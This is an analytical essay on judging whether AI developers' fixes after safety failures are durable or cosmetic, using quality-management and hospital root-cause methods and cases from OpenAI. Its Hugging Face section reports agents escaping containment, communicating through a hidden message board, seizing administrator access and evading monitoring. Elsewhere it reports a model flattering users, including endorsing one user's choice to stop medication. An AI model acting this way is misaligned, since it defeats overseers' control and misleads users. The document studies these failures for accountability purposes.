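# Telling durable remediation from cosmetic repair in AI developer conduct

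## What counts as remediation and why outsiders struggle to judge it

Remediation is what an AI developer does after a safety failure to repair the harm and keep the failure from happening again. It covers acts as different as withdrawing a bad model update, apologising, rewriting a policy and rebuilding the way the company approves releases. The companies that matter most here are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Much of what the public knows about their safety work comes from two kinds of document they write themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one requires. A system card, or model card, is published with a model and reports its safety tests and known limits.

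Durable remediation changes what an AI developer does and keeps working after public attention has passed. Cosmetic repair is a visible response that leaves the cause of the failure in place, even though the people behind it can be sincere. A developer that falls short usually announces a fix, and both kinds can look the same on the day of the announcement because the company names the problem, expresses regret and describes a new process in either case. Outsiders struggle to tell them apart because the evidence is inside the company or does not exist yet.

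### Correction and corrective action

Quality managers in manufacturing have long had separate terms for fixing a fault and removing its cause, which is part of the difference between cosmetic repair and durable remediation. ISO 9000, an international standard for quality management terms, calls the first a correction and the second a corrective action. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, quotes the 2015 edition's definition of a correction as "an action to eliminate a detected nonconformity", where a nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. ANSI's *Corrective Action vs. Preventive Action*, a guide from the American standards body, quotes the same edition's definition of corrective action as "action to eliminate the cause of a nonconformity and to prevent ...". A new edition, ISO's *Quality management* (2026), replaced the 2015 edition in May 2026 and modified some definitions. A glossary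 from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, makes the same distinction and adds that one nonconformity can have several causes.

A developer can fix the same failure durably or only cosmetically. Suppose a developer has promised in its safety framework to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. It then ships an update without the test. The engineers did not realise that the update counted as a new model, and the release software let them publish with no test result on file.

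The company can make a correction by running the missing test, publishing the result in the system card and withdrawing the update if the result is bad. This fixes the fault, but the next update can slip through in the same way. If the company also defines in writing what counts as a new model and sets its release software to block any model without a test result, it has taken corrective action, because these steps address the reasons the test was missed. A company that made only the correction might instead email its staff a reminder of the rule, which accident investigators rank near the bottom of corrective actions by strength. Both companies could then truthfully announce that they had completed the testing and strengthened their release process.

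Professionals also confuse correction with corrective action. In *Correct Me If I'm Wrong*, a column for quality managers, Nelson recalls a speaker who told a professional audience that if a company ships the wrong product, the corrective action is to send the right one. Nelson argues that this is only correction, and that nobody can take corrective action before finding the cause. Outsiders can therefore learn very little from a developer's use of the phrase "corrective action", but they can learn more from a statement of what caused the failure, which they can at least compare with the fix.

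### Why a company might build only the visible part

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how hollow structures can arise without bad faith. Organisations set up departments, policies and procedures partly because regulators, funders and the public expect a proper organisation to have them, so having them brings legitimacy. But following them strictly can interfere with the work, or one rule can conflict with another. Organisations therefore let daily practice diverge from formal structure and avoid inspecting the gap too closely. Hospitals, in one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, try to ignore information on cure rates. Sociologists call this gap decoupling, and people inside an organisation can sustain it just by trusting that their colleagues are doing what the policy requires.

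Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), pointed out that the word had come to cover two different gaps. Staff may not follow a policy, or they may follow it faithfully without achieving its purpose. The developer in the example would show the first gap if its engineers routinely overrode the block on untested models, and the second if every model went through a test too easy to reveal a dangerous ability. Bromley and Powell argued that the second gap was becoming more common as outside demands for accountability grew. This is a problem for anyone who relies on audits, because an auditor can confirm that a test took place far more easily than that the test was any good.

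Legal penalties can sharpen the incentive, as *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) argues about American companies.

- Under US law a company can reduce or escape liability if it shows that it had an "effective" internal compliance structure, which in practice means a code of conduct, training, monitoring, a way to report violations and a senior person in charge. Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, adopted in 1991, a judge multiplies a base fine by a figure between 0.05 and 4, and an effective programme can cut the fine by up to 60%.
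- The outward signs of an effective programme are easy to copy, and courts and regulators have trouble telling whether a programme works, especially after the event.
- Some misconduct pays. Penalties may be too low or detection too patchy, or managers may take the gains while the company bears the losses.
- A company in that position therefore does well to buy the visible part. It lowers its liability and protects its reputation without reducing the misconduct.

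Krawiec also concluded that honest companies have to buy the same apparatus, whether or not it helps them, because a company without it is treated harshly when something goes wrong.

Between 1994 and 2001 only two organisations received a lighter sentence for having an effective programme. This seems to count against the first step, because it makes the discount look like a poor reason to build one. Krawiec answered that most organisations that came up for sentencing were small, could not afford such programmes, and were ineligible anyway because their senior managers had taken part in the offence. Large companies usually negotiated a civil settlement or a plea, and their compliance structures counted in the bargaining.

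The evidence on whether the structures work is the weaker part of the case. Krawiec reviewed studies of ethics codes, programmes built to the sentencing guidelines and diversity training, and concluded that they gave too little support for the law's reliance on such measures. Krawiec also made a stronger claim, that a growing body of evidence shows the structures do not deter misconduct. This is harder to defend, because a company with a working hotline may uncover violations that another company would miss, so counts of violations could hide a real benefit. Krawiec also granted that most managers no doubt want to prevent violations and may use their compliance structures to do it.

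The point about copying applies even more strongly to AI developers. A court can order a company to hand over its records, and US prosecutors have since published the questions they ask about compliance programmes, but the reader of a system card has no such power. The point about incentives applies less closely. A safety framework probably helps a developer more by winning the confidence of customers, staff and officials than by reducing any fine, though Krawiec also counted market legitimacy as part of the reward. New York City's law on AI in hiring is closer to the original argument. It required employers to disclose their use of such systems and publish audit results but, as Xiao, Zou and colleagues note in *What Comes After Harm?*, did not require them to act on the findings. Critics said that employers could comply by publishing superficial results or inserting a human reviewer.

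A good reply to all this is that formal structures sometimes grow into real ones. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formal budgeting system largely for show, while officials went on allocating money as before. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people trained in the new methods. They believed in the system and put it into practice as their numbers grew. In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Tim Hallett described an American elementary school where a new principal began to enforce accountability rules that teachers had until then been able to keep at a distance, which caused the teachers considerable distress. These two cases show that the change can happen, but not how often it does. In both, it happened because someone arrived who wanted the rules followed. This is consistent with research Krawiec cites,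 which found that outside pressure tended to produce window dressing and that the commitment of top managers mattered more. An empty safety framework may therefore still be worth having if it gives a later employee something to insist on.

### What followed 1,060 AI incidents

Xiao and colleagues tried to count the kinds of response that follow harm caused by AI. They took all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents maintained by volunteers. Three researchers read the summaries and picked out 671 incidents in which someone had taken action beyond making statements. From a random sample of 200 of these, they built a list of ten kinds of response grouped under four goals, and a check of 20 more incidents found no new kinds. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to label the summaries and linked articles for the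 full set, marking which responses appeared and who had made them. On a sample of 200 incidents that human coders had also labelled, the model was right 87% of the time about the response and 79% of the time about who was responsible for it.

| Goal | Responses it covers | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Public outcry; statements by the party responsible | 54% |
| Attribution | Investigations; lawsuits | 47% |
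| Remedy | Penalties; compensation; removal of content or product recall | 25% |
| Reform | Shutting down a product or feature; design changes; changes to law or policy | 20% |

An incident can count under several goals. The figures are starker for AI companies alone. They made a public statement in 46% of incidents, changed a design in about 10%, and changed a law or policy in under 3%.

The categories line up roughly with the ISO terms. Removing harmful content is usually a correction, and Xiao and colleagues warn that similar harms may recur because the underlying flaw is still there. Corrective action would mostly show up under reform. But the coding records only whether someone reported a change, without testing whether the change worked or lasted, so the 20% should not be read as the share of incidents that led to durable remediation. The coding also counts shutting down a feature as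 reform, although the researchers note that companies need not explain or sustain such decisions and that similar features may reappear in modified form.

The study can also undercount remediation. Its repository draws mainly on news articles and other public sources, so it favours prominent cases and misses changes that a company makes without telling anyone. When the design software company Figma faced suspicion that an AI feature was reproducing copyrighted designs, its chief executive launched an internal review, but the company never fully disclosed the findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the review changed, if anything. The study's 13% error rate is also large relative to responses that appear in one incident in ten, so the figures for rarer responses are rough. Many of the incidents concern carmakers, police forces or delivery companies, so the study describes AI in general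 and applies only loosely to frontier developers. It does support a modest starting assumption that public statements are common after an AI failure, and that publicly reported changes to the system or the rules are much less common.

### Three ways a fix fails

A company may never carry out the fix it announced. It may carry out a fix that does not work, or make one that works and later remove it.

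The release block from the earlier example could fail in each of these three ways. In the first, the engineers never write the block, or they write it with an override that everyone uses. In the second, the block stops every untested model, but the test behind it is too weak to catch anything. In the third, the block catches two untested models in its first year. The next year, a manager under deadline pressure switches it off, or the company narrows its definition of a new model so that fewer releases need the test.

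Each failure calls for different evidence. Internal company records would show that a fix was never carried out. Identifying an ineffective fix takes someone with the skill and access to judge the test itself. Removal can only be detected over time, since even the chief executive cannot know on the day of the announcement whether the fix will still be there in two years. Nelson writes that a corrective action may not work because the company misdiagnosed the cause, chose an action that did not fully remove it, or implemented the action badly. Nelson does not list the later removal of a fix that worked. That omission matters for AI developers because they often release new models and rewrite their policies.

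Nelson's own factory example suggests that the size of a fix is a poor guide to its value. Workers had loaded some parts into a machine backwards, and the team that investigated first blamed loading by hand. That diagnosis would have justified new controls on every hand-loaded part. But the factory loaded 20 other kinds of part by hand and had never detected a problem with any of them, so the team looked further and found that the shape of these parts made them easy to reverse. The team built a jig, a simple guide that holds the part the right way round, and the problem stopped. Controls on every hand-loaded part would have looked more impressive, but the team judged that they would have added no value. A narrow fix like the jig can also last well, since it does not depend on anyone remembering why it is there.

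Sincerity is no better a guide. The factory team was just as honest when it was wrong about the cause as when it was right. Leaders who mean what they promise can misread the failure, lack the staff to carry out the remedy, or be replaced by successors who never made the promise. The reverse happened at the agency Tilcsik studied, where a system that began as a façade became real. The commitment of top managers does seem to affect how much misconduct a company has, but outsiders cannot observe motives directly, and motives can change without notice.

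Five criteria ask instead about things that can leave evidence outside the company:

- *Changed internal processes*: people in the company now work differently at the point where the failure arose. A fix that does not meet this criterion is a correction, whatever the company calls it.
- *Binding authority*: someone has the power to enforce the fix, and those who would rather drop it cannot override that person or take the power away at will. This detects the fix that holds only while it is convenient.
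- *Independent verification*: people whom the developer does not control can see enough evidence to find the fix wanting. Without it, a company can report success on a fix that it never carried out or that does not work.
- *Sustained updating*: the developer keeps applying the fix, and adapts it, as new models come out. The failure to look for is a safeguard that fitted last year's model and that nobody has revisited since.
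- *Survival through later policy revisions*: the commitment is still there, at the same strength, after the company rewrites its safety framework. This catches removal by redrafting, which a reader can miss entirely without setting the old text beside the new.

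## Whether a fix reaches the cause

A fix meets the criterion of changed internal processes when it changes the steps, incentives or defaults that produced the failure. Steps are what people do, in order, before a release. Incentives are what the company rewards, in its staff or in the training of its models. Defaults are what happens when nobody intervenes. In the example of the missed biological weapons test, a block on untested models changes the default, but an email reminder does not.

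To apply the criterion, an outsider has to find out what caused the failure and then judge how firmly the fix deals with that cause. Hospitals have standard tools for both tasks. These tools weren't designed for AI companies, and there is less evidence for them than their wide use suggests, but an outsider can start with them.

### How hospitals look for a cause

Root cause analysis is a structured investigation of what happened, why, and what would stop it from happening again. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required one after serious incidents since 1995, according to *Rebuilding trust in just culture*. A widely used version comes from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit. Under IHI's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, a team of four to six people starts work within 72 hours. The team interviews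 the people involved in the event, but they may not join it. It builds a timeline, compares what happened with what should have happened, and asks why each deviation occurred. It then lists the causes and proposes actions to address them, which a senior manager approves or rejects with reasons. The review should take no more than 45 days.

IHI does not accept human error as a root cause. If a well-trained person made a mistake on an ordinary working day, something about the work made the mistake easy, and the next person can make it too. Disciplining or retraining the first person doesn't change the work. Likewise, when an AI developer blames a failure on an engineer's misjudgement, the misjudgement may be real, but investigators still have to explain why the company's process failed to catch it.

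IHI also distinguishes process measures, which confirm that staff carried out an action, from outcome measures, which show whether it worked. For example, a hospital that introduces technology to get staff to clean their hands might observe 100 encounters between staff and patients in a week and look for 95% compliance as its process measure. The outcome measure would be a 20% fall in the infections that staff pass to patients, which takes longer to establish. An AI developer that announces it has added a test is at best reporting a process measure.

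### The action hierarchy

In 2001, the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, adapted a ranking of fixes from workplace safety. The ranking, which hospitals call the action hierarchy, places a fix higher the less it relies on people remembering to do the right thing. The table shows some of IHI's examples and how the same idea applies to the missed biological weapons test.

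| Strength | In a hospital | At the AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubing that fits only the correct connector; fewer steps in a process | The release software cannot publish a model without a test result |
| Intermediate | A checklist before surgery; computer alerts about drug interactions | The release software warns the engineer that a result is missing |
| Weaker | Training; a new policy; warning labels | An email reminds staff of the rule |

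IHI accepts weaker actions as stopgaps, and staff often need a policy or training before a stronger action can work. But IHI considers weaker actions unlikely to be enough alone, and if a review produces nothing stronger, it takes that as a sign that the review has failed.

Hospitals mostly choose weaker actions anyway. *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* (2024) tracked, until 2023, 148 corrective actions that came from a teaching hospital's reviews of 67 adverse events in 2020 and 2021. It rated 56.8% of the actions as weak, 24.3% as intermediate and 10.1% as strong, and the remaining 8.8% lacked enough information for a rating. Staff completed 97.6% of the weak actions, 80.6% of the intermediate ones and 73.3% of the strong ones.

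The last figure is rough because the study included only 15 strong actions, and four unfinished projects account for the whole shortfall. Still, the pattern shows how progress reports can mislead. The hospital could truthfully have announced that it had completed 90% of its rated actions, even though two thirds of the completed ones were weak. A developer that reports how many of its commitments it has met, without saying which, may be giving a similarly misleading figure.

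Findings from other hospitals are no better. In *Our first review*, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) rated 760 recommendations from 214 investigations in Hong Kong's public hospitals and found 2% strong and 82% weak. Training and education alone made up 61%. In many of the investigations, the investigators found that someone had broken a rule but did not ask why. In one case, a patient received the wrong dose of an antibiotic, partly because the nurse, dispenser and pharmacist had not understood one another. The investigators did not explain what had been unclear, and recommended telling other staff about the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

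Strong proposals can also weaken on their way through management. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* (Valkonen, Haatainen and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,463 reports from a Finnish hospital. In 253 of them, the person reporting the error proposed a strong fix. Only 25 of those led to a recorded strong action, and 98 led to a weak one. Managers did not have to document what they did, so the hospital may have done more than its files show. At an AI company, outsiders would normally see only the final promises, not what the engineers first asked for.

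None of these three studies measured whether stronger actions led to fewer repeat incidents. Kwok and colleagues noted that preventable incidents had not fallen as much as expected, despite hospitals' efforts at root cause analysis, and that researchers suspected weak recommendations were to blame. This may be right, but incidents would also persist if the whole method did little good. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) studied the workplace safety ranking in four English hospitals and described it as a ranking by "supposed effectiveness". The case for the hierarchy therefore rests mostly on engineering reasoning and on long use in other industries. That seems enough to justify doubting a response made up entirely of reminders and policies, but it does not justify confidence that a strong action will work.

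### Whether the ranking carries over to software and AI

Software fixes are hard to rank even within hospitals. IHI lists software changes as intermediate, but Valkonen and colleagues compared its hierarchy with two others and found that both put automation at the top. IHI's own worked examples are inconsistent. In one from its *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019), a patient goes home after a chest X-ray that needs a follow-up, and her family doctor never hears of it. The stronger fix is a system that automatically flags such results to the doctor and requires an acknowledgement. The deciding factor seems to be whether a person can ignore the software, so an alert that a doctor can dismiss belongs in the middle, below a block that nobody can bypass.

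A software block is also easier to remove than most physical fixes. A hospital that replaced a revolving door with a sliding one would need builders to reverse the change, while an engineer with the right permissions can delete a release block in minutes. The durability of even a strong software fix therefore depends on how well the developer controls who may change it.

The hierarchy's designers treated human forgetfulness as the main threat to a fix. They had no reason to consider that an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by using software tools, may respond to a barrier by searching for a way around it. A barrier that doesn't depend on employees' memory can therefore still fail quickly against an agent.

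Retraining a model has no clear place on the scale. It resembles staff training, which ranks at the bottom, but its effects are not lost through staff turnover or forgetting. But nobody can inspect a retrained model the way Nelson's factory team could inspect its jig. The only way to know whether retraining has removed a bad tendency is to test for it, and a test may miss the situation in which the tendency returns. Retraining is therefore best judged by outcome measures alone.

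### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users instead of giving them sound answers. Users reported that it praised absurd business ideas and endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. These corrections did not change OpenAI's process.

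OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) appeared on May 2 and is unusually specific about causes.

- The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that steers a model during training. People tend to like agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that this change, combined with others, had weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.
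- OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its own published rules for model behaviour told the model not to be sycophantic and staff had discussed the risk for some time.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. OpenAI launched on the strength of the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call".

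IHI would not accept the last of these as a root cause if the explanation stopped at a bad decision, but OpenAI went further. It said that its formal grounds for blocking a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and that it had used its tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to stop a release. The testers' doubts were therefore not formal grounds for overriding the numbers.

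OpenAI then listed what it would change. The strengths in the table apply the hospital ranking to the promises as OpenAI worded them.

| Promised change | Cause it addresses | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch | Testers' doubts overruled by user data | Weaker as a policy; stronger if a failed check stops the release |
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | Missing tests | Intermediate |
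| Add an opt-in trial phase "in some cases" | Problems that internal tests miss | Intermediate when used |
| Give more weight to hands-on testing | Testers' doubts overruled by user data | Weaker |
| Improve standard tests, A/B tests and checks against its behaviour rules | Missing tests | Intermediate, but vague |
| Announce updates and explain their known limits | None of the three; it helps users notice problems | Weaker |

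The promise to block launches matters most because it is aimed at the cause: it would change whether testers' concerns or user data prevail when the two disagree. OpenAI committed to holding back a model on qualitative evidence alone, even if the A/B test looked good. But someone still has to invoke the rule, probably under pressure to release and with figures showing that users like the product. The promise is still only a policy, because OpenAI did not say what level of concern would trigger a block or who would decide.

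The opt-in trial may also miss sycophancy, because volunteers who sign up to try new models may like a sycophantic version, as the users in the A/B test did. The trial is still an improvement because volunteers can explain what they notice, while an A/B test mostly records ratings, preferences and usage.

The largest gap in OpenAI's published fixes concerns the reward signal, the cause closest to the fault. The measures on the May list would help OpenAI catch a sycophantic model or warn people about it, but they wouldn't make training less likely to produce one. In an earlier post, OpenAI had promised to refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy, but it gave no detail. It may well have changed the signal without describing the change, since developers rarely publish their training methods.

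There is also a dispute about whether OpenAI named all the causes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials at US agencies, notes that the update came after a year in which OpenAI dissolved a major safety team and reportedly cut the time and resources for safety testing. The brief does not show that these cuts caused the failure. But if testers had too little time, giving them another test would not solve the problem, and nothing in OpenAI's list deals with time or staffing.

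The former officials concluded in July 2025 that outsiders could not know whether OpenAI had kept its promises. OpenAI had published summaries of its fixes without technical details and had not arranged independent verification. Some of the promises are easier to check than others. Release notes are public, so a reader can see whether they describe known limits. OpenAI can publish a sycophancy test score in a system card, but the score would show only that someone ran the test, not that a bad result would have stopped the launch. Outsiders can see the blocking rule applied only if OpenAI holds back a model because of its behaviour and says so.

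Measurements of sycophancy could in principle show whether OpenAI fixed its process. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) cites a 2025 Stanford study that found a sycophancy rate of 58% across GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google on mathematical and medical questions. A single figure for three companies cannot show whether one of them improved. That would require running the same test on OpenAI's models from before the update and on each release since.

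On June 12, 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena, an order to hand over records. Tech Times reports that it covers model sycophancy, user engagement and internal policies, and that OpenAI said it would engage constructively. Internal records could resolve questions that the former officials had to leave open, such as who approved the April update and how OpenAI tested its fixes. The subpoena itself does not show that OpenAI broke its promises.

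### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had received several warnings beforehand. OpenAI's accounts show what it corrected at each point and what it left in place.

The first warning came in late May. Agents in training were supposed to work alone and, in many cases, without internet access, but they had begun using an internal OpenAI service as a message board, and some had reached the internet. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw both behaviours at the time. It described no correction at this stage. The board stayed up for weeks, while OpenAI went on training the model that later drove the breach.

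That delay may have made the later problem worse. OpenAI found afterwards that some of its training had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and that this behaviour increased during a training run. It also found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents had increased. If OpenAI had traced the May sightings to their cause, it might have changed the training as well as the internet controls.

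On June 27 a security monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and recognised that agents were using the service as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI corrected nothing, although staff had now noticed the message board twice.

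Investigators looking for the root cause would start from the on-call decision and ask why it seemed reasonable. It probably did partly because the run continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. The responders also may not have known about the May sightings, and OpenAI has not said whether they did.

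OpenAI acted on July 5, after heavy agent activity had knocked out the service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Over two days, they took the service offline, revoked the agents' access, fixed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

OpenAI's security team wiped the message board during the rebuild but did not intend this as a fix, although it can look like one. OpenAI wrote that the rebuild "had the side effect of clearing the message board", and that the leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or grasp the significance of the agents' communication. By July 8 agents had found another way to leave messages and had regained internet access.

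Much of the July 5 work would rate well on the hospital scale. Removing a shared login and blocking a vulnerable path are changes to the system that work without anyone having to remember them, and they dealt with the particular weakness the agents had used. But the agents were still inclined to look for ways out and could still reach a shared service, and nobody was watching their reasoning.

OpenAI had corrected nothing more by July 11, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, because it did not know what was happening. It already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run them on these evaluations. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents on July 20, about a week after the fact, as *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026)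 pointed out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI largely agrees. It wrote in its post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", although the technical report, published the same day, uses "could have".

### How strong the August 2026 plan is

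OpenAI's first steps after July 19 were again mostly corrections. It stopped the evaluation, locked away the model responsible, cut off network access and paused some of its model training. On August 26 it published a plan of action covering security, monitoring, model training and incident handling.

The security measures are the strongest by the hospital ranking. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines and uses technical controls to block it from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. It is also adding a second layer of network controls, so a single failure should not let an agent out. This is a better design than closing one weakness at a time, because OpenAI now assumes that agents will find weaknesses it does not know about. The stronger design is needed because OpenAI deliberately runs some evaluations without the safeguards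 it uses in its public products, to learn the most a model can do, and containment in those tests depends mostly on these barriers.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for every training run and evaluation in which a model uses tools, if the model is at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had also used hindsight to make the monitors in its investigation better at spotting the behaviour involved, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of failure.

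The new rule on alerts most directly addresses what happened on June 27. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, the run continued unless someone decided to stop it. On June 27 the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have required a pause if the alert had counted as severe and had come through a system the rule covers.

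Whether it would have counted is unclear, because OpenAI was still developing its scale for rating the severity of alerts. The rule still depends on people, who are "expected to" comply. It therefore ranks as intermediate at best. OpenAI is also working on a system that would automatically end an evaluation if nobody responds to an alert, which would rank higher.

The changes to training target the agents' behaviour itself. OpenAI is expanding its use of scoring that rewards a model for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping safely, and is building exercises that teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. This addresses a real cause, because agents that gave up safely would have had less reason to look for a way out. On the evaluation behind the breach, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that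 agents discussed on the message board. But OpenAI has published no figures showing that retrained models behave differently, so the change can't yet be judged by its results.

The plan is weakest on escalation, where the dates from May to July show the clearest failure inside the company. Staff saw the message board in May and again in June, but the people in charge of the July response did not know about it. OpenAI's answer is a protocol that will define when to raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a run. In hospital terms, this is mostly new policy, which counts as a weaker action. The protocol was also unfinished. The technical report lists it under "Changes made", but much of what follows describes what OpenAI is developing or will do. OpenAI also said it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signals.

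A weaker action may be unavoidable here. Software can require every alert to reach a named person, but someone still has to recognise that a research team's odd observation should go to the security team. IHI would at least want each action to have one responsible person, a completion date and a way of measuring success. OpenAI's published plan gives no names or deadlines for the unfinished items, though the company may have set them internally. The outside investigation of the incident did not cover OpenAI's planned remediation, according to METR (2026), one of the two research groups that carried it out.

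## Whether anyone has binding authority to enforce the fix

The second criterion is whether anyone has binding authority to enforce the fix. OpenAI, for example, has not finished its protocol on who may stop a run. Unless someone can overrule them, the managers who built a good process can suspend it the first time it delays a product.

Companies often describe this authority in a word or two, such as "oversight" or "veto". It is easier to check in parts:

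- Who may stop a launch or a training run, and on what grounds?
- Who may overrule them?
- Who appoints and removes them?
- What staff and information do they have?
- Who outside the company can enforce the rule if everyone inside would rather drop it?

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows three conditions of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An outside body must be able to see what an organisation does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. Rost rates American regulation of AI medical devices as strong by this measure, partly because the Food and Drug Administration can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. That rating is one analyst's judgement, but the three conditions are a useful check on any claim that a regulator has a company under control.

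### A veto that nobody can use

Suppose the developer that shipped an update without running its biological weapons test responds by setting up a release committee. Three directors may veto any release, and the company truthfully announces that it will not release a model over their objection.

The committee has no staff. The product team sends it a ten-page summary on a Thursday for a launch the following Tuesday, and the launch goes ahead unless someone objects by Monday night. One director asks for the raw test results and gets them a week after the release. Another wants to object, but the chief executive points out that customers already know the launch date. The full board, where the chief executive's allies have a majority, chooses the committee's members and can replace them at any meeting. After a year the committee has reviewed twelve releases and vetoed none.

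Nobody in this example broke a rule, and most of the weaknesses are easy to fix. The release software could require a recorded approval from the committee, so that a launch no longer goes ahead when the committee doesn't respond. The committee could hire two engineers with access to the test data, and the company could stop announcing launch dates before the review. Protecting the members from removal is harder because a board normally controls its own committees, so the protection usually has to come from a promise to an outside party.

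### How OpenAI's safety committee got its powers

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. The members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter became its chair, and the board gave it power to oversee and delay launches. The board made these arrangements by resolution and could have repealed them.

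In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had controlled the business. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities with assets in the state and could have objected to the change. He agreed not to, on conditions that OpenAI accepted in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

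| Question | What the memorandum provides |
|---|---|
| Who may stop a launch? | The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. It also gets "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. |
| Who may overrule the committee? | No clause gives the company's managers that power. On safety and security, the company's board must "consider only the Mission", which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. |
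| Who appoints and removes its members? | It is a committee of the foundation's board. Its chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year one more foundation director must stay off that board too. |
| What staff and information does it have? | The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably requires. The chair may attend the company's board meetings and receives the board's papers on safety. |
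| Who outside can enforce this? | The attorney general, in the San Francisco Superior Court. |

Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, obtained similar terms. They include the second foundation-only director and advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original proposal, mainly because of the mission-only rule.

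The memorandum is much harder to undo than the 2024 resolution, because OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's written consent. Its weak point is that OpenAI can still change the committee. Under the memorandum, the committee "will continue to have" its authority, but the next sentence requires only advance notice to the attorney general of material changes to that authority. OpenAI must give at least 21 days' notice before it changes the company's mission or hands over control of the company, but there is no minimum notice period for changes to the committee's authority. A foundation board that wanted a weaker committee could give notice and act, and the attorney general would then have to decide whether to sue. The memorandum also has no clause protecting Kolter or the other members from replacement.

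If OpenAI breaks the memorandum, the attorney general can go to court, presumably to ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. No clause sets a fine, blocks a launch or reverses the restructuring. He also reserved all his other rights, including his ordinary powers over charities. Because he relied on information from OpenAI, a serious falsehood in it might let him reopen the deal, though unwinding it now would be very disruptive. All these remedies take longer than a model launch.

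### The critics' report card

In October 2026, a year after the deal, *OpenAI Report Card* judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The report appears to come from EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations. The coalition had asked the attorney general in May to revisit the agreement.

The report card's central claim, that the two boards almost entirely overlap, is correct. A clause-by-clause review by Not For Private Gain (2026) in September named ten foundation directors, all of whom except Kolter were also on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the foundation's board on September 9, so two of its eleven directors are now not on the company's board. His appointment came about six weeks before the deadline, although the report card criticizes it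 as coming "at the last minute". It fully met the memorandum's requirement, which did not call for more than two such directors or for the second to join the committee.

The overlap matters because the foundation's board controls the committee. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. These directors have a legal duty to put the mission first on safety, but they could also replace a committee that applied that duty more strictly than they wanted.

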